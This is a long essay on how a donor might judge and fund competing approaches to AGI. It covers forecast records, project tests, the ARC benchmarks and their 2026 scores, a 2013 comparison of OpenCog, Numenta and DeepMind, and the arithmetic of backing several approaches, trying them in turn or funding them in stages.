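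These four results are too few, and too closely related, to prove that experts generally forecast better. When the institute scored all the questions that had come due, including those on other subjects, neither group was significantly more accurate. The laundry forecast also shows that AI researchers can be too optimistic, especially about robots.

Benjamin Todd's 2026 check of forecasts also found that AI experts had underestimated progress. Many have doubted that the approach behind this progress can lead to AGI. In a survey published in 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The much smaller Cybernews survey of October 2026 found less doubt, but its question was different.

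It is too early to say whether the 76% were right. Researchers who underestimated the speed of progress may also have underestimated what scaling can do, but a method can improve quickly for years and still lack something essential. AI companies have also kept changing their training methods as they enlarge their systems, so their results may never show what scaling alone could have achieved.

A funder can use these records to check an adviser. If an adviser says that a project is decades too early, the funder can reasonably ask what progress in AI they expected five years ago. If AI has advanced much further than they expected, the funder should allow for earlier dates than the adviser gives, though the adviser's criticism of a particular design may still be sound.

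### What medical grants can't tell an AGI funder

The caution measured at NIH is too small to justify ignoring an expert's refusal. The expert described earlier endorses 90% of sound proposals, and a refusal from that expert cuts the chance that a proposal is sound from 2% to 0.2%. If caution made the expert endorse a quarter fewer sound proposals, about the largest penalty in Azoulay and Greenblatt's results, a refusal would still cut the chance from 2% to 0.7%.

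Reviewers may penalize an AGI project for novelty much more than they penalized the medical school proposals. Even the strangest of those proposals combined familiar medical subjects, and reviewers could judge them by the accepted methods of their field. An AGI design may rest on a theory of intelligence that the reviewer rejects. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel medical proposals, and nobody has measured how it grows for proposals more novel than those.

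Medical researchers can also usually publish useful results within a few years, so economists can count papers, citations and patents and compare thousands of grants. A half-finished cognitive architecture may produce little that anyone wants to cite. If economists judged AGI projects by citations after five years, they would probably favour projects that publish useful parts along the way, whether or not those parts lead to AGI.

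The agencies studied also make thousands of awards, so a few large successes can make up for many failures. A donor who can fund only one AGI project can't spread the risk this way. Even if reviewers reject too many risky ideas on average, that donor still needs a reason to think the idea they back is a good one.

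## Tests a donor can apply to competing approaches

A donor who can't judge a theory of intelligence can still check what its supporters have promised, built and admitted. One test is weak evidence, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose a sound project is three times as likely as an unsound one to pass each test. If 2% of projects are sound, passing one test raises the chance that a project is sound to about 6%, and passing three independent tests raises it to about 36%. In practice the tests aren't fully independent, because an able team will do well on several whether or not its theory is right.

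### Checking the system

The easiest test is to ask the applicant for a written prediction that could fail, stating what the system will do, by when, and who will judge it. A good prediction can be judged before the donor's next payment, and supporters of other approaches expect it to fail. The donor and applicant should also agree in advance on how to score it, which ARPA and its speech researchers failed to do with HARPY.

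Able people often misjudge how long advances in AI will take. In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov forty years after the prediction. A missed date may therefore be better evidence that a team misjudged the difficulty than that its approach is wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public forecasts about AI. Five had come due by September 2026, and only one of those was correct.

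The donor can also ask to see the system attempt tasks its developers did not choose. The Animal-AI Olympics, a contest described in GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, worked this way. Entrants had the names and brief descriptions of the test categories, such as spatial reasoning and object permanence (knowing that a hidden object still exists). They could practise on 300 similar problems but saw only their score in each category. A donor could do something similar on a small scale by paying a puzzle writer to invent twenty tasks after the developers have handed over the program. The result is good if the program handles most of the tasks competently without any changes and does better than a simple program written for those tasks.

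Developers can build a lot of their own intelligence into the preparations. Researchers working with Duke University gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. With this harness, the model scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A donor who saw only the first game would have been badly misled. The test can also be unfair to a half-built cognitive architecture, for the reason Goertzel and Wigmore gave.

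Replication means that people outside the team get the same result. A donor can ask for the name of someone with no stake in the project who has replicated the result, or pay a graduate student to try for a few months. Publishing the code helps, but getting the same numbers by rerunning it confirms only that the program does what the team reported. An outsider who builds a new, working version from the written description provides better evidence. A failure to replicate may mean only that the description was poor, and a small field may have nobody willing to try. Even a perfect replication doesn't show whether the result is a step towards AGI.

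### Improvement with more data and computing

Some systems improve at a regular rate as their developers add data and computing. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of this pattern, known as a scaling law, for language models. Over a more than millionfold range of computing, a model's error in predicting the next fragment of text was roughly proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power of −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore cut the error by about 11%, and halving the error would take about a million times as much computing.

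A funder can use such a curve without understanding the network. The team runs a few small versions, predicts the result of a larger one, and then runs the larger one. Runs costing $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million would let a donor check two predictions before committing $10 million. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final error of GPT-4 from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. A correct prediction is harder to fake than a demonstration, which a team can rehearse.

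A donor should compare how quickly each method improves with more computing, as well as its current score. Suppose one method starts with an error 20% lower than its rival's, but its error falls by only 5% with each tenfold increase in computing, while the rival's falls by 11%. The rival will overtake it after roughly a 2,600-fold increase. A donor who compared the two only at the size they could afford would pick the method that does worse at larger scale.

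Scaling laws describe a model's error in predicting text, but a donor mostly wants to know whether the model can do a person's job, and no formula converts one into the other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to this by timing people on software tasks and finding the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. The first rate means about 3.3-fold growth a year and the second about 6.5-fold, so a funder who extrapolates the trend has to choose which rate to use. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for even faster progress, perhaps to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but the systems had not reached that length.

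A smooth curve can also describe a wasteful method. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been training networks that were too large for the amount of text used. Their model Chinchilla beat one four times its size that had taken about as much computing to train. The earlier curves were accurate for the method OpenAI had measured, but they were a poor guide to how to spend more money on training.

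The test's most serious limit for early financing is that a design on paper has no scaling curve, and neither does a cognitive architecture held back by missing parts rather than by a lack of computing power. A donor who insists on seeing a curve will therefore mostly fund deep learning.

### Checking the team

Venture funds put great weight on the founders, though there is little evidence that this helps them choose well. A donor can learn more from a team's record by asking for a list of what the team said it would do in earlier projects and what it finished, including the failures. The best evidence is difficult technical work completed in the same field, while success in business is weaker evidence. Judging teams by their record also favours people who have worked on popular approaches, since they have had more chances to finish something.

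The donor should also ask the team for the strongest objection a rival would make, ask an actual rival whether the team has stated it well, and then ask the team to reply to it. A team that can't state the objection to the rival's satisfaction probably hasn't thought about it. In a good reply, the team concedes something and names an observation that would show who is right.

Goertzel made this kind of useful objection to deep learning when GPT-3 was still the best-known language model. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, he argues that neural networks store vast numbers of shallow patterns instead of building a model of the world. He mentions a network that was asked how to fit a large table through a small door and suggested a table saw, as if that were a saw for cutting tables. He saw no evidence that such networks could learn from a few examples as people do, or even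 as a smart dog does. The objection was specific enough to check, and some results from 2026 described below count against it. But a donor who heard it at the time could easily have found it decisive, because a layman is likely to side with whoever argues better, and even an objection that is right about the current version of a system can be wrong about later ones.

The last question a donor can ask is what result, by what date, would make the team give up its design. A specific answer is a good sign, especially from people who have dropped an idea before. Many researchers will find the question hostile, and a team that wants the money can name a stopping point and later explain it away. A strict limit can also end good work. If a donor had given neural networks ten years in 1987, when CIFAR offered Geoffrey Hinton his fellowship, the money would have stopped fifteen years before his group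 won the image-recognition contest. Applying the limit to one design is safer than applying it to a whole approach.

### The AGI roadmap

These checks would be much easier if every project took the same tests. Twelve researchers worked toward common tests at a workshop at the University of Tennessee in 2009. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) described seven scenarios that could serve as milestones. In one, a program learns to play many video games, including games its developers have never seen. In others, a robot attends preschool, a program works through a school reading course, or a robot enters a stranger's house and makes coffee.

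The roadmap also listed 14 areas of ability, such as memory, planning and social interaction. Adams and colleagues suggested that a system that did well on tasks from a quarter of these areas, in several scenarios, could claim interesting progress. Doing well in half the areas would be very substantial progress, and doing well in 90% would mean the system was close to the goal. A donor without technical training could apply this rule if someone had written the tasks and the scoring.

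Adams and colleagues left both for later, and nobody seems to have finished them. They didn't put the abilities in a fixed order because deep-learning researchers tend to start with vision and movement, while researchers who use logic start with language and inference, so a fixed order would have favoured one side. They declined to organise a contest for the same reason, and saw no obvious way to derive an exact measure. They also worried that a long list of tasks would reward a collection of special-purpose programs with a switch to choose between them.

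Practical obstacles also made adoption harder. Nearly every project that gave its AI a real or simulated body had built its own incompatible one, so a team would have had to redo much of its work to enter a shared scenario. It would have gained little, since no funder had promised to pay for results. The article by Adams and colleagues did receive attention, with 150 citations in the Scopus database. Google DeepMind addressed the missing tests more directly in March 2026, when it published the list of ten mental faculties by Burnell and colleagues and opened a contest to build tests for them.

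### The General AI Challenge

Marek Rosa, who made his money from the computer game *Space Engineers*, founded the Prague company GoodAI in 2014 and put $10 million into it. In 2017 GoodAI announced $5 million in prizes for progress towards human-level AI. The first round was for "gradual learning". *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) defines this in a way a donor can follow. A program should solve a new task in fewer steps if it has already learned earlier tasks than if it starts fresh, and it should still be able to solve the earlier tasks quickly afterwards.

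Entrants trained their programs on a public set of simple tasks in which the program exchanged bytes with its environment and received rewards. GoodAI kept a different set for the evaluation. To win, a program had to complete every task in that second set within 24 hours, and the one that took the fewest steps would come first. A separate prize for the best idea did not require a working program.

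More than 500 people registered, but GoodAI received only 13 entries (Rosa, 2017, *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*). None solved the whole evaluation set. The jury named no winner in either category and divided $7,000 among four finalists. In the next round, in 2018, GoodAI offered $15,000 for ideas on avoiding a dangerous race to build AI (Danaylov, 2018, *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*). GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* describes only these two rounds. Their prizes came to about $22,000, less than 0.5% of the sum announced.

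The first round protected GoodAI's money well, but GoodAI learned very little from it. When every entry fails an all-or-nothing test, a funder can't tell which came closest or which approach to support. A prize also pays only after the work is done, so it mostly attracts people who can afford to work unpaid. One finalist, a Microsoft engineer, put in over 150 hours in the evenings and at weekends, which is only about a month of full-time work. To award the prize for the best idea, GoodAI needed a jury to judge untested designs, which donors already had to do.

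### The ARC tests

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first of the ARC tests in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, because practice alone can make a system good at an old one. His foundation, ARC Prize, reports the best scores only on puzzles it has kept from the public. It also checks that people can solve them. Every puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

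The foundation's 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. The best scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle, and ARC Prize did not award the grand prize. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needs divided by the number the system needs, squared. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%.

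The table gives the score of the best model tested at launch, from The Decoder, and later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | – | – | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
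| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 went from almost entirely unsolved to solved in less than six months, far less than the term of a typical grant. In July, Alberto extrapolated the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and expected this to happen by the end of the year, but it happened sooner. The benchmark's score squares a ratio, which probably made the rise look more sudden than it was. The harness also made a large difference. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, the largest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7% with the minimal harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models on equal terms, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

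Even so, the result is strong evidence that a deep-learning system can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its notes included compact rules for how each game worked, which is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's view that deep learning finds shallow patterns. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people.

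ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, and it does not call Astra an AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, however, reported at the time that the foundation presented the test as a warning of AGI's arrival. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. A funder who uses a benchmark to trigger a decision should write down beforehand what a full score would change.

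The table also shows that comparing projects by a single test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on the newer ARC-AGI-3, one scored 72% and the other less than 3%.

Leaderboards favour whoever can spend the most, so a donor interested in neglected approaches should also look at cost. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a 2026 program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner. Combined with that winner, it reached 31.53% in the contest. The combined score is far below GPT-6.2's, but it shows that the program finds some answers the winner's neural network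 misses. A donor could pay for the next version out of pocket.

### OpenCog, Numenta and DeepMind at the end of 2013

The tests are easier to judge on real projects. Suppose a donor on 31 December 2013 was choosing between OpenCog's cognitive architecture, Numenta's brain modelling and DeepMind's combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning, using only what each had published.

| Test | OpenCog | Numenta | DeepMind |
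|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions | A schedule up to 2023; first stage apparently late | Predictions about the brain, without dates | None |
| Tasks it was not built for | Virtual pets and reasoning from text; no outside test | Forecasts and warnings from streams of business data | Seven Atari games with one design |
| Improvement with data and computing | No curve | No curve | Scores rose with training; no comparison of sizes |
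| Replication | Open code since 2008 | Open code since June 2013 | No public code; paper 12 days old |
| Record | Sixteen years on related systems | Palm computers; eight years on the theory | A failed games company; research in neuroscience and AI theory |
| Reply to a rival | Fourteen claims a critic can attack | A book-length theory a critic can attack | Little published |
| Point of giving up | None | None | None |

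OpenCog had been the most open about its plans. It promised video-game characters with "toddler-level" intelligence by 2012, an artificial scientist running its own small laboratory by 2018, and full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. But in October 2012, *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) still described a design that existed only partly in code. *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, a proposal for work starting in May 2013, had much the same goal as the 2012 stage, but for a robot. Its first milestone included an "initial evaluation" on a vocabulary test for young children but set no minimum score, so the robot could meet it even with a poor result.

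Funding may explain some of the delay. OpenCog's *Roadmap* for 2011 and 2012 made its vision and language milestones depend on a fundraising drive. The longer schedule gave donors no point at which to stop funding, because even if the underlying ideas were profoundly wrong, the stated response was that the timeline might need to be revised and extended.

Goertzel helped critics by listing fourteen claims that a reader should accept before accepting the design. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be a 23% chance that all fourteen were true. This is only a rough guide, because the design might work even if one claim were false, and several claims overlap. But a donor could have sent the list to three experts and asked which claims they rejected. Goertzel also warned that outsiders might not recognise progress. In a June 2012 email quoted by Bromer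 (2012), he compared OpenCog's experiments to the Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tests, which were meaningful to the brothers but not to people who doubted their theory.

Jeff Hawkins published eleven testable predictions in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. One was that cells in every area of the cortex would become active before an expected event. Confirming all eleven would support his theory of the brain, but not necessarily the claim that software based on it would be intelligent. Numenta's software did useful work on streams of data such as electricity use, but the company had not shown that it beat standard methods across a range of tasks chosen by others.

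DeepMind's case rested almost entirely on one paper, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues posted on 19 December 2013. They trained a neural network on each of seven Atari games, giving it only the picture on the screen, the score and the possible moves. They used the same design and settings for every game, except for one small change in *Space Invaders*. Their method beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. It scored only about a tenth as much as the human on *Q\*bert* and did even worse on *Seaquest*.

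Performance on tasks the system was not built for separates the projects most clearly of the seven tests, and it favours DeepMind. Dated predictions also separate them, but unfairly, because only OpenCog had given a date publicly. A donor should have asked all three for one in private. DeepMind comes last on open code. The team's record could favour any of the three, depending on whether the donor values persistence, business success or scientific training. None of the three had a scaling curve or a stopping point.

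Because deep learning went on to dominate the field, a donor comparing the approaches today may give too much weight to the test that DeepMind passed. A donor can guard against this by using a standard set before the result, such as the 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues, who included Goertzel. Its video-game scenario called for a program that sees only the screen, uses the ordinary controls and learns from the score, which closely matches what DeepMind did. Adams and colleagues had even worried that *Pong* might be too hard to start with, and it was one of the three games on which DeepMind's network beat the expert. The match was incomplete, since DeepMind's researchers knew the games in advance and trained a separate network for each, but DeepMind was still ahead on a milestone that supporters of other approaches had helped to write.

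A donor in 2013 could still have had reasonable doubts. Atari games give a clear score every few seconds, and the network did worst in games that require planning further ahead. If Goertzel and Wigmore were right about partly built minds, OpenCog's thin results were also only weak evidence against it. The paper justified favouring DeepMind, but not ruling out the other two.

When a donor applies the tests matters as much as the tests themselves. A month earlier, DeepMind had published very little about its main work, so the same comparison would not have put it clearly ahead. Its investors had put in nearly all of their £41 million by the time the paper appeared, so they were not persuaded by a result that outsiders could check.

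## Backing one approach or several: the arithmetic

A donor who was unsure about OpenCog, Numenta and DeepMind at the end of 2013 could have funded all three. Shane Legg had proposed something similar on his blog in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. He imagined a parent organisation, "a kind of AGI VC company", that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and take on new teams with new ideas. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

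Legg contrasted this plan with the Singularity Institute's view. As he understood it, the Institute thought AGI was so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He compared such an effort to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail.

### What the Singularity Institute wanted

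Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, also thought the institute had implicitly concluded that it had to develop AI before any other group did. He found it hard to imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Defense Department.

In September 2008, Legg put his own objection to Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In that post, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising that he was not ready to build an AGI. Legg wrote that the institute was unlikely to finish first because it was one small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He also thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that good behaviour was not a module of an AI, and that designing a friendly AI meant designing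 an AGI with much of the range of possible solutions ruled out as unstable.

The institute's official position was broader. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described promoting friendly AI as its main approach, but they said the institute was too small to do all the research and hoped to start several programmes elsewhere. These included copying the brains of people with known motivations, modelling the risks of AI, and improving institutions. In an article published by IEET, a technology-ethics organisation, Ben Goertzel summarised the institute's view as the "Scary Idea" that advancing towards AGI without a provably safe design would very likely end the human race. This view rules out projects without such a design, but it would allow a second project that had one. The institute had also helped to start OpenCog,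 which had no proof of safety.

Legg's description therefore fits Yudkowsky better than it fits the institute's published plans. Yudkowsky still held much the same view in 2013, when he said in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* that civilisation was not dealing with the problem by itself, so the mission was to "just go do it".

### The chance that at least one approach works

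Legg's case for several teams rests on a simple formula. If approach *i* has a chance pᵢ of working and the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying together the chances that each approach fails. With five approaches at 10% each, the chance that all fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%, so the chance of at least one success is 41%. Each addition helps a little less than the one before. The first approach adds 10 percentage points and the fifth adds 6.6.

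The arithmetic depends heavily on whether the approaches succeed or fail independently. The table shows what happens when a single obstacle, such as computers that are too slow, would defeat every approach at once. Each approach still has a 10% chance on its own.

| Approaches backed | No shared obstacle | 50% chance of a shared obstacle | 80% chance of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
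| 2 | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 20% |

In the last column, the second approach is worth having, but the next eight together add only five percentage points. The total can't exceed 20% however many approaches are backed, because the obstacle is present the other 80% of the time.

AGI projects share many possible causes of failure. They buy the same kinds of computer, hire from the same universities and read each other's papers. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, so rival teams draw on the same list. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, warns that attempts are more alike when a single organisation launches them all and favours certain broad approaches. Legg's parent company would run that risk, since the same few people would pick every team. Backing one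 deep-learning laboratory and one brain-modelling group probably spreads the risk better than backing four deep-learning laboratories.

### Running approaches side by side or in turn

At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson studied when it is worth backing several approaches at once if only one will be used. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, when it is very uncertain which alternative is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

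Nelson's 1961 article on the subject, which Scherer retells, uses the example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of testing as a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. When the Air Force builds several prototypes, it picks a good design to finish if the tests find one.

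Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype and trying another only if the first design is poor. The table adds a version of this with up to three attempts, in which the Air Force develops the third design whatever the tests show. The last column adds Nelson's cost of delay, $1 million a month.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
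| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Developing two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than developing one, because having a second often keeps the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Trying designs one after another is cheapest but slowest, and it becomes the best plan in the table if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

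Funders can also combine the two methods. Scherer calculated the best plan for research in which each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the attempts must start in the first year, the best number is 108, with a 66% chance of at least one success. If the funder can spread them over two years and stop after a success, the best number is 174, with an 83% chance. The second plan takes about five months longer on average but is considerably more profitable. Spreading the work over a third or fourth year adds little.

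The atomic bomb is the best-known real case. American officials initially supported five ways of producing the material for it, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five by perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 officials thought the centrifuge was one of the two best, but they cancelled its production plant within a year because it proved unworkable at the time. Decades later it became the preferred method of poorer countries. If the officials had backed only their favourite, they might have chosen the centrifuge.

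AGI meets Nelson's first two conditions, since the advance is enormous and experts disagree about the route. His third, that prototypes are cheap, is more doubtful. A small neural network can serve as a cheap prototype, but a cognitive architecture that does nothing until most of its parts exist can't be prototyped cheaply. The harm from delay is also disputed, since an investor loses by waiting but a safety-minded funder may value the extra time. If delay is a benefit, the case for trying approaches one at a time is even stronger.

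### Which approach to try first

A funder who tries approaches in turn has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for someone facing a row of closed boxes. Each box costs a known amount to open and contains an uncertain reward. The searcher can open any number of boxes but keeps only the best reward found. Weitzman gave each box a number, z, defined by

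cost = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here x is the reward in the box and E means the average over everything the box might contain. For someone already holding a reward worth z, the average gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it, so opening it and leaving it closed are equally good. Weitzman proved that the searcher should next open the closed box with the highest z, and stop when the best reward so far is higher than the z of every closed box. This rule is easy to apply because each z depends only on its own box.

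Suppose two projects each cost 10 to try. The safer one, S, pays 60 with probability 0.8, and the riskier one, R, pays 200 with probability 0.2. For S, 10 = 0.8 × (60 − z), so z is 47.5. For R, 10 = 0.2 × (200 − z), so z is 150. R has the higher z, so the funder should start with it, even though S is worth more alone (an expected gain of 38, against 30 for R). Starting with R gives an expected gain of 60.4, compared with 58.4 for starting with S.

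The difference comes entirely from avoiding unnecessary trials. A funder who starts with S will always try R next, because a reward of 60 is well below 150, and so will always spend 20. A funder who starts with R can stop if it succeeds, which happens one time in five and saves 10, or 2 on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains Weitzman's own example in the same way, saying that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

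Choosing the right order matters much less than being able to try both. In this example, choosing the better order adds 2, while having R available as well as S adds about 22. In Weitzman's example, the better order was worth 56.3 and the worse one 55.9. A funder with enough money for only one project should pick S. Weitzman warned that his rule does not determine the best order when the searcher can open only some of the boxes.

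Weitzman's result is also not a general argument for long shots. R goes first because its prize is much larger. When every project leads to the same prize, z is the prize minus the cost divided by the chance of success, so the funder should start with the project that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. Most AGI founders say they are pursuing the same prize. If they are, a design with a 2% chance that costs $5 million should come before one with a 10% chance that costs $100 million, but only because it is so much cheaper. Founders can't justify choosing an unlikely design over a likelier one by pointing to the enormous value of AGI, because both would bring the same value.

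Weitzman listed several conditions his model leaves out, and some apply directly to AGI:

- **Shared causes of failure.** When the contents of the boxes are related, opening one also teaches the searcher about the others. Weitzman thought this was a reason to start with a box that resembles many others, but doubted that a simple rule could capture it. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, later showed that a rule like Weitzman's still works for many kinds of learning.
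- **Income along the way.** A cheap, low-risk project may deserve to go first if it earns money while the search continues. Deep learning had this advantage once its intermediate systems began to sell.
- **Stopping halfway.** Weitzman's searcher pays the full cost of a box before learning anything, but a funder can often pay for part of a project and then withdraw.

### Paying for a small step first

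Staged funding takes advantage of that last possibility. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a probability p of being based on a sound approach, in which case it pays 1,000. Funding it outright gains 1,000p − 100 on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 10%.

Suppose the funder first pays 5 for a trial that every sound approach passes, but so do 20% of unsound ones. The funder pays the project's cost of 100 only after a pass. Before subtracting the cost of the trial, a sound approach brings a net 900 and an unsound one that passes loses 100. If p is the probability that an approach is sound, the expected gain is 900p − 20(1 − p) − 5, which is positive when p is above about 2.7%. With a trial that costs a twentieth as much as the project, the funder can reasonably consider approaches that would otherwise be far too unlikely to succeed.

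Much depends on how well the trial separates sound approaches from unsound ones, the subject of the tests described earlier.

| Sound approaches that pass | Unsound approaches that pass | Lowest p at which the project is worth starting |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | No trial | 10% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 90% | 9.6% |

If 90% of unsound approaches pass and p is 8%, a pass raises the chance that the approach is sound only to 8.8%, which is still below 10%. The funder should therefore withhold the remaining money whatever the result, and the 5 spent on the trial is wasted. A trial of this kind could be an impressive demonstration that most teams could have prepared. The third row shows a milder form of Goertzel and Wigmore's problem, in which a good design often looks bad when half-built.

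A funder who is already confident in an approach may also not need a trial. The trial that 20% of unsound approaches pass saves 80 on average when the approach is unsound, so it is worth paying 5 for unless p is above about 94%. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies this choice in Weitzman's setting by letting the searcher take a box without looking inside, which can change both the best search order and when to stop.

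Legg's plan combines staged funding with backing several approaches, which can greatly raise the chance of success. A donor with 250 to spend might face ten independent approaches, each with a 5% chance of being sound. Funding two of them outright costs 200 and gives a 9.75% chance that at least one works. The donor could instead spend 50 on trials of all ten and 200 on two that pass, chosen at random if more than two do. If 20% of unsound approaches pass the trial, the chance of success rises to about 32%. If 90% of them pass, it is about 11%, barely better than funding two without trials.

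Dropping the teams that fail to make progress works only if the parent organisation can recognise progress. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* includes a similar condition, that early work must substantially reduce the uncertainty. The Dartmouth grant did not produce information that could do this, because nobody had agreed what a good result would be.

### Where the models fail

**Scarce talent.** These models treat each project's chance of success as fixed, but it depends on who works on the project, and more money can't increase the number of experienced researchers. If one team with all the best people has a 30% chance of success, and five teams with a fifth of them each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is only 23%. Splitting researchers across different approaches does less harm than splitting them within one, since a specialist in cognitive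 architectures may add little to a deep-learning team.

The shortage affected both sides of Legg's argument. A supporter who replied in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* thought that with enough money the institute could assemble a competent team, but was less confident that it could attract a large share of the talent working on AGI. The same shortage may explain why researchers in the 2009 survey described by AI Impacts expected extra money to make little difference.

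The formula for backing several approaches assumes that the donor can afford to take each one far enough to work. If it costs 300 to find out whether an approach is sound, a donor with 1,000 can test three. If the donor splits the money equally among five, each gets 200 and stops before showing whether it is sound. In Scherer's simulation, which had a few very large prizes, raising the cost of an attempt from $6,000 to $8,000 cut the best number of attempts from 50 to 20, though the exact figures varied by chance.

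Deep learning makes this worse because each stage can cost many times as much as the last. A donor may be able to afford ten trials but not one full-sized system, so the value of the trials depends on someone richer paying for the rest. Google did this for DeepMind and took control of the company in return. A donor who wants a say in how the finished system is used would have to secure it before the richer funder steps in.

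Success can also do harm, which the arithmetic so far has left out. If a safe AGI is worth 1,000 and an unsafe one does 10,000 worth of harm, success is worth having only if the AGI is safe more than about 91% of the time. At 90%, a success loses 100 on average, so every extra approach that raises the chance of success leaves the donor worse off.

Weitzman's model can include some of this danger. He noted that opening a box could carry a chance of a catastrophic accident that ends the search and destroys all the rewards. In the example of S and R, if S carries no such risk, the funder should try S first only when R's risk is above about 26%. But an accident in this model only leaves the searcher with nothing, whereas an unsafe AGI could greatly harm people who never invested in it.

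Other teams may build AGI whatever the donor does, in which case the donor's money matters mainly by changing who gets there first. Suppose a machine built by anyone else would have a 50% chance of being safe. A highly constrained project that is 95% likely to be safe but has only a 1% chance of finishing first raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.45 percentage points. A group of teams like Legg's that is 60% likely to be safe and has a 20% chance of finishing first raises it by 2 points.

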